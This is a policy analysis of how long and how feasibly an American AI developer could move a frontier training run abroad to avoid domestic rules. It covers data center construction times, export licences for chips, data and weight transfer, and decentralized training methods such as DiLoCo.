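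The first Colossus data center in Memphis holds the record for speed, at 122 days. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes its owner, xAI, as saying that it was told to expect 24 months. But xAI started with an old Electrolux factory, brought in mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits. A developer abroad could also look for an empty factory, but it would still need a great deal of power nearby and a host government willing to be flexible about permits.

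A site rarely opens at full capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a 100 MW data center takes twelve months to get there after its first chips start running. This delay matters a lot for training because the reference run needs the whole cluster at once, while a customer-facing service could start with the chips already installed.

OpenAI's site in Abilene was quicker. Its first phase, with 147 MW, had power after 13 months. If those months ended around June 2025, when the first chips arrived, the site reached roughly the size of the reference cluster about six months later, a little over a year and a half after work began. This is probably the best guide to how quickly a well-funded company can build on bare land when the local authorities support it.

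### Estimates for five countries

The next table gives Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimates of time to power. The second-to-last column adds their twelve-month ramp, and the last also adds the 100 days of the reference run.

| Country | First chips running (months) | Full capacity (months) | Reference run finished (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | 34 | 37 |
| United States | 24 | 36 | 39 |
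| United Kingdom | 34 | 46 | 49 |
| South Korea | 40 | 52 | 55 |
| Germany | 42 | 54 | 57 |

The American estimate has the best evidence behind it. It is based on 20 of the 23 American sites in Epoch AI's database, leaving out three that had no start date. Sites that mainly generated their own power took 13 months on average to reach first operation, and those that mainly used the grid took 25. The estimate raises these figures to 18 and 30 months, partly because queues have grown since the earliest of these projects and partly because Epoch AI may tend to pick unusually fast ones. The 24 months in the table is the midpoint, so an actual American project would more likely take closer to 18 or 30 months, depending on its main source of power.

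The 22-month estimate for the Emirates relies largely on a single unfinished project, Stargate UAE, and on a projection of when it would open. Work there began in mid-2025, and Epoch AI's median projection is that the first 1.4 GW will be complete by January 2028, about two and a half years later. The first chips should be running well before that, so the estimate is plausible, but it leaves out any delay from the war in Iran.

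The paper reports moderate-to-high confidence in its American figure and moderate-to-low confidence in the others, which combine a few reference projects with the authors' judgment. The two-month difference between the Emirates and the United States is too small to mean much, but the 18-month difference between the United States and Germany is more likely to be real.

Individual projects can be much slower than these averages. According to planning documents, a 720 MW data center in Northumberland, England, is due to open in 2030 and reach full size in 2036. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call this case extreme. All their estimates assume a "reasonably favorable" regulatory environment within each country, which in the United States means Texas rather than Massachusetts.

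### Opposition to data centers in the United States

That assumption about Texas may not hold for long. Many Americans have turned against data centers because they use electricity and water and create few local jobs. Data centers were a potent issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). By then, local opposition that blocked municipal permits had become a bottleneck for the industry.

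*Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) counts more than 40 local measures passed that month to pause or restrict construction, including at least 17 outright bans. New Democratic governors in at least nine states, including Texas, had campaigned on pausing development or on restrictions such as renewable energy requirements. Several more local votes are due by early 2027. Before the elections, Brookings had already noted county moratoriums in force, bills for statewide moratoriums, and governors turning to new taxes on data centers' energy use.

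Congress, by contrast, has voted to speed up federal permits. The Senate passed a permitting bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November (Geman 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*). The House followed on 1 December by 249 to 176, and President Trump signed it two days later as the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (Portuondo 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*).

The act tightens the deadlines for environmental reviews, which now often take five years or more, and exempts projects with little federal involvement. Opponents generally have 150 days to challenge an approval in court, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews for energy and infrastructure* (2026). The act also expands federal authority over the route of some interstate power lines, makes it harder for officials to revoke permits, and includes provisions to make data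 centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Many environmental groups opposed it, and Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called it the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history.

The act should help most with transmission lines. New lines would ease the shortage of grid capacity, though probably not for several years, because they still have to be built. The act will do much less about local opposition, because most data centers stand on private land and need approval mainly from state and local authorities. Liu and colleagues report that opponents don't expect it to hold them back, and that it could even intensify the backlash. In July, Willson (2026) described in *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* how a court ruling that narrowed the Clean Water Act was already letting new data centers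 move faster through federal permitting.

All this gives American companies a reason to build abroad that is unrelated to rules on training. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, one more year of delay would drop the United States from second place among the ten countries to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada. President Trump wants companies to stay, and in November he threatened those that build abroad with "a tremendous tax", though he gave no details. If opposition at home keeps growing and Trump doesn't act on his threat, companies will build more large clusters in other countries, and some of those clusters could later host a run that a developer wants to keep out of the United States.

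### Building time and model generations

For a developer that already has a cluster in Texas and a run ready to start, building abroad takes far too long. The first chips would start running after 22 months in the Emirates, nearly seven times the length of the reference run, and after 42 months in Germany, nearly thirteen times its length. Even with a ramp as short as Abilene's, the run at the Emirati site would finish about 31 months after approval.

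OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-6 between 2023 and 2026, less than two years per generation, with improved versions in between. A developer that responded to a new rule by starting to build a data center in Abu Dhabi would therefore miss about one generation before it could switch on the first chips, or about two if it built in Germany.

The site also needs more power than the run that prompted it, because frontier runs may grow during construction. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the power needed for frontier runs grows at the same rate, 200 MW today corresponds to about 920 MW in 22 months and 3,700 MW in 42. The 42-month figure extrapolates far from a short trend, and growth may well slow before then. But even at 920 MW, on-site gas turbines become hard to rely on, and the developer again has to wait for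 a grid connection.

Building abroad would add little or no delay for capacity that a developer was going to build anyway. A frontier developer always needs its next cluster, and by these estimates a new site in the Emirates takes no longer to build than one in Texas. The developer could keep using its current cluster in Texas for everything the rule allowed. A company that expected strict rules in 2029 could start building abroad now and have the option of moving training there by then.

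Building abroad could therefore let a developer avoid a permanent rule that it sees coming two or three years ahead, such as a licensing system with a long transition period. It can't help a developer avoid a rule that takes effect within months, because the developer would have to comply or stop training large models until the new site was ready. A pause of six months or a year would end before the first chips were running.

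Lawmakers often give an industry several years to adapt to a major new rule. If the rule applies only to training on American soil, three years' notice would give a developer roughly enough time to bring a site in the Emirates to full capacity. A shorter transition would make moving abroad harder, and so would a rule that applied to the company wherever it trained. But a shorter transition would do little to keep runs of 10²⁶ FLOP from moving, because some existing foreign clusters are already big enough for them.

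## Chip supply and export licences

A foreign cluster for the reference run needs about 100,000 Blackwell chips, all subject to US export law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which makes the rules, eased them for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026. In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened them for Malaysia and four other countries where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on illegally. Both changes make allowances for American companies, so an American developer can now send chips to many of the plausible host countries freely or with only a duty to report.

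### What counts as an export

BIS has long treated any physical shipment of hardware out of the United States as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A developer that ships its own servers from Texas to its own subsidiary in Abu Dhabi is exporting them, even though it sells nothing, and it needs a licence whenever a chip seller would. If the reference cluster were made up of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, moving it this way would mean shipping about 1,400 of them.

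US export rules also apply to chips that have never been in the United States. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and many go straight from Asian server factories to their buyers. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States controls chips that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach in November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The regulations also cover reexports, which go from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, such as a new company taking over servers in Johor.

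Chip licensing is not an obstacle for an American developer that can find an available cluster to rent abroad. A developer that rents an existing cluster in Norway, for example, exports no chips, and whoever installed them has already dealt with any licence. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export regulations. The November rule narrows that position for customers from China and other arms-embargoed countries.

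### Controlled chips and restricted destinations

The regulations rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the main threshold at 4,800 and also covered some weaker chips with high performance per unit of chip area. Any chip a developer would want for a frontier run is well above the main threshold.

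Whether a shipment needs a licence depends mainly on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the November rule restores the licence requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, Russia and most of the Middle East. The rule also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

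| Destination | Licence for advanced chips, December 2026 | If the recipient is an American company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norway, United Kingdom, Germany, South Korea | not normally | not normally |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | required since 19 November | exempt, if the shipper meets reporting duties |
| United Arab Emirates | required, unless BIS has approved the recipient | the same, but a local subsidiary can seek approval |
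| Saudi Arabia, Qatar | required | required |
| China | required | required |

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China, but only for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. An American developer could not count on getting a modern cluster in China.

Other rules depend on who uses the chips. A company headquartered in China needs a licence to receive them anywhere in the world. This requirement dates from November 2023. BIS confirmed it this year because many in the trade were unsure whether it was still in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

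The November rule extends the same idea to remote use. A shipper now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. This threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, at about 90,000 H100 equivalents, would be nearly 120 times the threshold. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media.

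The remote-use rule could affect an American developer in Johor because of its data center's other customers. BIS describes American companies as exempt from the five-country requirement, but the remote-use rule applies to the whole data center, with linked data centers counted together. If a campus also serves ByteDance, a shipper might therefore need a licence for an American tenant's chips. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

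Under the same rule, data centers that were providing this much computing to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS will decide case by case. The rule also contains what Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some of the earlier arrangements were legal, which may make owners more eager to replace their Chinese tenants.

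### Who applies and how long it takes

Whoever ships the chips applies for the licence. This is usually the server maker or the cloud company for new chips, and the developer for servers it already owns. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under the regulations, the government has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the clock stops while it waits for more information from the applicant or assurances from a foreign government. A large cluster in a sensitive country is the kind of case where it would ask for both.

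Licences come with conditions, mostly meant to keep the chips and the computing away from China. Even where no licence is needed, the November rule requires data centers and chip exporters to check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

In July BIS moved the Emirates to group A:5, which gets the most favourable treatment in the regulations. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests. The change makes more licence exceptions available, but advanced chips have separate rules. Some press reports wrongly took the change to mean that anyone in the Emirates could now import AI chips without a licence, an error that Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects.

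Under those rules, BIS names companies in the Emirates that can receive certain advanced chips without a licence or licence exception, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Other companies there can ask to join the list, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) says these include subsidiaries of American AI companies. So a developer could set up an Emirati subsidiary, have BIS approve it once, and then bring in chips without waiting for a licence each time. It would still have to screen its business partners, check how the chips will be used and keep records.

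### The Gulf approvals

The Emirates also offer the best measure of how long approval takes in practice, because both governments announced the deal before most of the licences were issued.

| Date | Step | Quantity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 May 2025 | The two governments unveil a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi | 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year for the country |
| September 2025 | Microsoft receives licences for its Emirati data centers | the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip |
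| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department authorises sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi company | the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each |
| 10 July 2026 | BIS upgrades the Emirates and starts its list of approved recipients | none stated |
| 18 November 2026 | Epoch AI still records no operating chips at Stargate UAE | 0 |

*Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the annual figure and notes that the two sides were still working out the details and security measures in July 2025. In November 2025, Microsoft announced its licences and the Commerce Department announced the authorisations for G42 and Humain.

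G42 waited just over six months after the announcement for authorisation to buy chips, nearly twice the length of the reference run. But the wait probably did not delay Stargate UAE, because G42 received permission about a year before it was likely to have room for all the chips. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to 9 June 2025, and a satellite picture from 16 November, three days before the authorisation, shows the first two buildings only partly constructed.

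Six months may be a poor guide for other cases. The period is counted from a political agreement rather than an application, so it includes time the governments spent negotiating over security. But both countries' leaders wanted this deal, and a developer without such support, applying for a site in a country the US government trusted less, could wait much longer. If its building were already finished, every month of waiting would delay the run.

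The quantities are also too small for the reference run, even combined. The 35,000 chips authorised for G42 are equivalent to about 88,000 H100e, a little over a third of the reference cluster. Microsoft's 60,400 A100s, converted by TPP, add about 19,000 H100e.

### What 100,000 chips a year would fill

Epoch AI reports that export agreements seem to allow G42, Oracle or both to acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year, which would be a fifth of the UAE's total. If these are Blackwell chips, each equal to 2.5 H100s, one year's allowance comes to 250,000 H100 equivalents. That would nearly fill the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, which should hold 253,000. Filling a full gigawatt would take five years' allowance, or one year of the UAE's entire quota.

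Epoch AI nevertheless projects that the site will reach a gigawatt by about January 2028, with 2,021,000 H100e. The projection assumes that the later buildings will use newer chips, which do more computing per watt. If the allowance runs from 2025 through 2027 and the buyers can carry over what they don't use, they would have 200,000 chips left after the first phase. Those chips would have to supply about 1.77 million H100e, or almost nine H100e each. Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, are rated at about that.

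This works only if the allowance is a number of chips, regardless of how powerful they are, but the authorisation for G42 was set in Blackwell equivalents. The full site would need about 808,000 of those, or eight years' allowance, and American companies would have to bring in most of the hardware under their own licences. The list of approved recipients may have made the old quantities less important, since a company on the list no longer needs a licence for the chips the list covers. Whether Stargate UAE needs licences would then depend largely on whether the company receiving the chips, probably G42, is on the list.

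One year's allowance of 100,000 chips would be enough for the reference run. A run of one million H100e, which may soon be realistic, would need four years of the same allowance with Blackwell chips and a little over one year with Rubin chips.

### Waiting for the chips themselves

A company with an export licence still has to find a seller that can deliver the chips. Nvidia's large customers order far ahead, because chip packaging and high-speed memory limit how many chips the industry can make. In October 2024, Morgan Stanley analysts who had met Nvidia's management reported that Blackwell chips were sold out for the next twelve months. A year later, Jensen Huang put orders for Blackwell and Rubin through the end of 2026 at about $500 billion. These figures are old for this market, but Huang's plan to bring 400,000 chips online for a single model suggests that competition for supply has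 not eased.

Epoch AI's cost figures imply that the reference cluster's servers and networking would cost about $5 billion, or 1% of that $500 billion order book. Nvidia could supply that many chips, but other companies ordered first, and it has little reason to put a new buyer that wants a cluster for 100 days ahead of customers that buy every year.

A developer with chips already on order can avoid the queue by redirecting them. Oracle, for example, could send a shipment meant for Texas to Abu Dhabi if the recipient had approval, but the Texas site would then stay empty for longer. Since OpenAI and Anthropic lease most of their computing, the decision would often belong to a cloud company that also has other customers to consider.

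Much of the wait for chips and export licences can overlap with construction. Epoch AI expects the first two buildings at Stargate UAE to open about 18 months after land clearing starts. If approval takes six months and a new chip order takes a year, neither should delay the opening. The waits matter more to a developer that wants to start next quarter in an empty building that already has power. Even in Norway, where it would not normally need a licence, it might wait a year for chips unless it had its own to send.

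### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came close to limiting how much frontier training could happen abroad. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with looser requirements for trusted ones. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes three tiers. Eighteen close partners in the first tier, including Norway, would have had unrestricted access. China and other arms-embargoed countries in the third tier would have faced an effective ban. All other countries, including the Emirates and Malaysia, were in the second tier and would have faced caps.

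The ordinary cap for a second-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, a fifth of the reference cluster. Large cloud companies could apply for a broader authorisation, which allowed them to put no more than 7% of their AI computing in any one second-tier country and required American companies to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Under the 7% limit, a company would have needed about 3.6 million H100e in total to place the reference cluster in Abu Dhabi.

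The rule would have done little to stop a move to a first-tier country. An American cloud company with one million H100e could have put up to half of them in Norway, enough for almost two reference clusters. Rhodium Group infers that one purpose of the rule was to concentrate frontier training in the United States and among trusted partners. The caps and the requirement to keep half at home are consistent with that purpose.

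The Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to comply with the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but most of the text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it. The confusion over Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries arose because the Diffusion Rule had moved an older requirement into a part of the regulations that BIS was no longer enforcing.

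BIS can impose restrictions quickly. The November rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, with a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. A developer planning a foreign site faces the risk that the destination's status will change after it has paid for the building but before the chips arrive. Whether Washington would use this power against an American developer depends on politics as much as on law.

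### Whether weights need a licence

Sending a model's weights abroad does not need a separate licence today. The Diffusion Rule would have changed this by creating a new export classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers don't publish the weights). According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, the rule included a worldwide licence requirement for these weights as well as for chips. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, so the reference run would have been well above it.

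The tiers would also have applied to model weights. A developer could have sent weights to trusted partners under an exemption, but sending them elsewhere would have been harder. As Morrison Foerster notes, the November rule deletes the classification, the only US export control written specifically for model weights.

More general rules still prohibit a developer from, for example, sending weights to a company under US sanctions or knowingly using them to help a foreign weapons programme. Neither rule would normally affect an American company that sends a partly trained model to its own rented cluster in Norway or Abu Dhabi. If the developer trains the model abroad from the start, bringing the finished weights home is an import into the United States, and any restriction on that step would have to come from the host country.

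## Moving the training data and the weights

Weights need no export licence of their own, so the practical questions are how long the files take to copy, what else the developer needs from the network connection, and whether several smaller foreign sites could share one run.

### Transfer times

Suppose the developer leases a dedicated 100 Gbit/s link from its home data center to the foreign cluster. The link carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, or about 1.08 petabytes (PB) a day. This capacity is modest by industry standards. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the capacity of MAREA, a single transatlantic cable, at 200 Tbit/s, 2,000 times as much.

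Developers rarely disclose the size of their models, so the sizes here are illustrative. The example model has five trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and is trained on 50 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The largest model for which Epoch AI had both figures was Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, with two trillion parameters and more than 30 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. If every parameter were used for every token, the example model would need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the total for the reference run.

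Each weight takes two bytes. The training state also includes a more precise copy of each weight and running averages of past updates, which can bring the total to about 16 bytes per weight. A token takes about four bytes. The figure for video and images is a guess at the size of a large collection.

| Files | Size | Time at 100 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Gbit/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | 10 TB | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
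| Training state | up to 80 TB | 1.8 hours | 18 hours |
| Text | 200 TB | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days |
| Video and images | 5 PB | 4.6 days | 46 days |

The last column uses the speed that Epoch AI assumes for an ordinary business internet connection. Links seldom run at full speed, but even at half speed the faster link would deliver all the text for a 100-day training run in nine hours.

The run could also start before all the data has arrived. Sending 200 TB of text over 100 days takes only about 185 Mbit/s, and sending 5 PB of video and images takes 4.6 Gbit/s. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run over the ordinary internet that worked this way. Participants downloaded pieces of the data ahead of time and replaced used pieces in the background.

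### The hard drives flown to Malaysia

At least one Chinese developer has moved its training data by plane. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, Wall Street Journal, 2025) reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each carrying 15 hard drives. The drives contained 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips so they could train a model there and take it home.

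Some later accounts give a much larger figure. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives 80 TB per drive, or 4.8 PB in total. The original report is more naturally read as 80 TB in total, or about 1.3 TB per drive, which is an ordinary amount.

The company chose to fly because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. Sending 80 TB takes two months at about 120 Mbit/s, a speed that many homes have. The 100 Gbit/s link would carry the same data in under two hours. The use of suitcases therefore suggests that the company had a slow connection, and a developer with a fast one would have no reason to copy the method.

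Before the trip, the engineers spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data had left China. The company had first rented from the same data center in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its suppliers began checking more strictly who used the chips, the data center asked the company to rent through a Malaysian company instead, so it registered one with three Malaysian directors. The engineers split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs. An American developer could move its own data openly, though it might still need a local company.

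The engineers brought back several hundred gigabytes, including the model's parameters. The 100 Gbit/s link could carry that in about a minute. The Malaysian government was checking the story a week after it appeared, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

The operation was also small. If each server had the usual eight chips, the company was renting about 2,400 chips, compared with about 100,000 in the reference cluster.

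### Running the training from home

Researchers need a working connection throughout a run to monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. Large clusters break down often. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

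Most of these interruptions don't require any data to cross a border. The cluster saves its training state to local storage and restarts from there, and technicians on site replace the broken parts. If the developer also wants a daily copy of the full training state at home, sending it takes less than two hours over the 100 Gbit/s link. If the link fails, the cluster can keep training, but staff at home get no updates until the link is restored.

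The distance causes little trouble. Epoch AI puts the delay in optical fibre at about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a signal would take about 130 milliseconds to go from San Francisco to Abu Dhabi and back by the most direct route. Real cables are longer, but a researcher reading charts and typing commands would barely notice the delay. A permanent connection creates a more serious risk by giving thieves another way to reach the weights.

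### Personal and licensed data

Legal review may delay the data transfer longer than network speed does. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company can generally send personal data out of the European Economic Area only if the European Commission has judged the destination's protection adequate or the company has put safeguards in place, such as standard contract terms. Norway belongs to the area, so a developer could move personal data there from Germany without meeting either condition. A company that has already brought data from Europe to the United States often faces conditions on sending it anywhere else.

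The United States has no general ban on sending personal data abroad, but since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of sensitive data, such as health records and precise locations, to China, Russia and four other countries, and to companies they own. The rule could block some of the data for a training run in Inner Mongolia, but would not normally affect one in Norway or Abu Dhabi.

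Whether a developer can move licensed data abroad depends on the contract. A publisher or data supplier can limit where the developer stores copies and which outside companies handle them, and business customers sometimes require their data to stay in a particular country. Most of these contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell how much of a frontier developer's data they cover. American developers defend much of their copying as fair use, but copies on a foreign server fall under the host country's copyright law, which may be stricter or more lenient.

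A developer can renegotiate, or leave out the difficult data and accept a somewhat weaker model. Either way, it has to work out which rules apply to which files. For a collection from thousands of sources, this could easily take longer than any transfer in the table. A developer that expected to train abroad could do this work in advance.

### Reinforcement learning across borders

In reinforcement learning, some machines generate practice answers while others use the scored answers to update the weights. The machines that generate answers must repeatedly receive the updated weights. If the whole process runs inside one foreign cluster, this traffic stays on the local network. It becomes a problem only if the developer puts the two groups of machines in different countries.

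The answer machines can use slightly old weights, and developers often let them run two to five updates behind, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The 100 Gbit/s link can deliver a new 10 TB copy of the example model every 13 minutes. If each update takes ten minutes, the weights in use would be one to three updates old, which is within the usual range. If each update takes three minutes, they would be four to nine updates old, and the developer would want a faster link or compressed weights. The answers are mostly text and add little traffic.

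The start-up Prime Intellect has already trained this way over the internet. More than 800 groups of machines contributed answers for its 32-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-2. Generating the answers took four times as much computing as updating the weights. If a frontier run had the same ratio, the developer could keep generating answers at home and send only the updating abroad, a fifth of the computing in this stage. This might avoid a training-stage rule, depending on whether the rule counts generating answers as part of training.

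### Why a run is hard to split

No operating foreign site except Johor is large enough to finish the reference run in a reasonable time, so a developer might try to combine several smaller ones. The simplest way is to split the data. Each site holds a full copy of the model, processes its share of a batch of text and calculates gradients, which are proposed changes to the weights. The sites exchange and average their gradients, then all apply the same update before the next step begins.

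If the sites didn't exchange updates, their copies of the model would drift apart, and the developer would have several models, each trained on only part of the data. But the exchange makes every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how a slowdown or failure in one place can stall the whole run.

The gradients are about as large as the weights, so each exchange in the example would move 10 TB and take 13 minutes at 100 Gbit/s. Epoch AI estimates that the largest useful batch grows with the square root of the amount of training data, which suggests about 170 million tokens for this model. The run would then have about 290,000 steps, and each would have to take about 30 seconds for the run to finish in 100 days. If a 13-minute exchange followed every 30 seconds of computing, the chips would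 be idle 96% of the time and the run would last about seven and a half years.

A faster network solves the problem over moderate distances. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, each exchange has to finish in 1.5 seconds, which requires about 53 Tbit/s. This is more than a quarter of MAREA's capacity, so it would be hard to arrange between continents. On land, companies can lay their own fibre. Epoch AI estimated that a hypothetical network of 23 American sites along 4,800 km of fibre, with much faster connections than this example needs, would cost about $410 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

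Companies already train across sites in this way. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested the approach with a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 km apart. Google also used more than one data center for its first Gemini model, though Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances are unclear. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, November 2026) reported that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to join clusters in different regions.

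These networks suit companies that own their sites and expect to use them for years. A developer renting three foreign data centers for 100 days would have little time to get permits and lay cables between them, so it would probably have to lease enough existing fibre.

### Synchronising less often

A developer can also reduce how often the sites communicate. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

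1. Every site starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for a set number of steps, often dozens or hundreds, and ends with slightly different weights, θₘ.
3. The sites calculate how far each of them has moved and take the average. For M sites, this is Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ).
4. A second optimiser, the procedure that turns such differences into updates, uses Δ and the direction of earlier rounds to produce new shared weights. The next round starts from these.

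According to Epoch AI, sites can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. In the example, 500 steps of 30 seconds take just over four hours, so a 13-minute exchange adds about 5% to the run. Exchanging every 100 steps adds 27%. Sending each number with four bits instead of 16 would cut the 27% to about 7%.

Later versions reduce the waiting further. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into pieces and sends them at different times while training continues. SparseLoCo, which was used to train Covenant-72B, sends only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096 and saves the rest to add to later rounds. Lidin and colleagues used it to shrink each exchange more than 146-fold.

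Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's 2026 version, also lets the sites train at different speeds. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested it on two generations of Google's chips, with the slowest group running 18% behind the fastest before they added further variation. The model scored about as well as one trained with every group waiting for the others, and no group stood idle. This would help a developer renting abroad, because its foreign sites would probably have different chips.

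### The largest models trained this way

The largest well-documented model whose training over the internet has been completed appears to be Covenant-72B, from March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and an ordinary internet connection. On standard tests the model was broadly comparable to Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text.

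Tests with larger models provide less evidence about quality. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 107 billion parameters on 160 chips, using software to slow the connections between servers to 1 Gbit/s. Their method was 357 times faster than exchanging gradients at every step over the same slow connections. After only 4,000 steps, the model's loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training. It therefore typically gave the correct next token about a quarter less probability than ordinary training did, though they call the difference negligible. In *Bittensor This Week*, Victor reports a demonstration by a project called Chutes, which used a model of 176 billion parameters on four internet-connected machines.

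The next table compares the main tests.

| Run | Parameters | Connection | Measured result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | internet | chips computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | internet | chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | mostly home internet | 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 2–5 Gbit/s between four US regions | more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation |
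| DiLoCoX | 107 billion | simulated 1 Gbit/s | loss of 4.20, against 3.90 |

Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B with a different method, in which each participant held only some of the model's layers. Most participants had consumer graphics cards, so professional data centers with leased links should lose less than Pluralis-8B did. The Google result comes from *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), which also reports that Gemma 4 models trained with its method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

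Splitting a run adds waiting time and can also reduce how much the model learns from the same amount of computation. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one site to eight with DiLoCo had the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If this loss of efficiency follows a smooth curve, two sites would need about 14% more computation than one, and four sites about 31% more. Google's newer results look better. With eight groups of chips, a five-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 on text tasks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and the method seemed to do relatively better as models grew.

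All these models took far less compute to train than a frontier model would. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the reference run would take roughly 2,700 times as much. Google's five-billion-parameter test took only about 3 × 10²² FLOP. A developer splitting a frontier run across continents would rely on methods that nobody has publicly tested near that scale.

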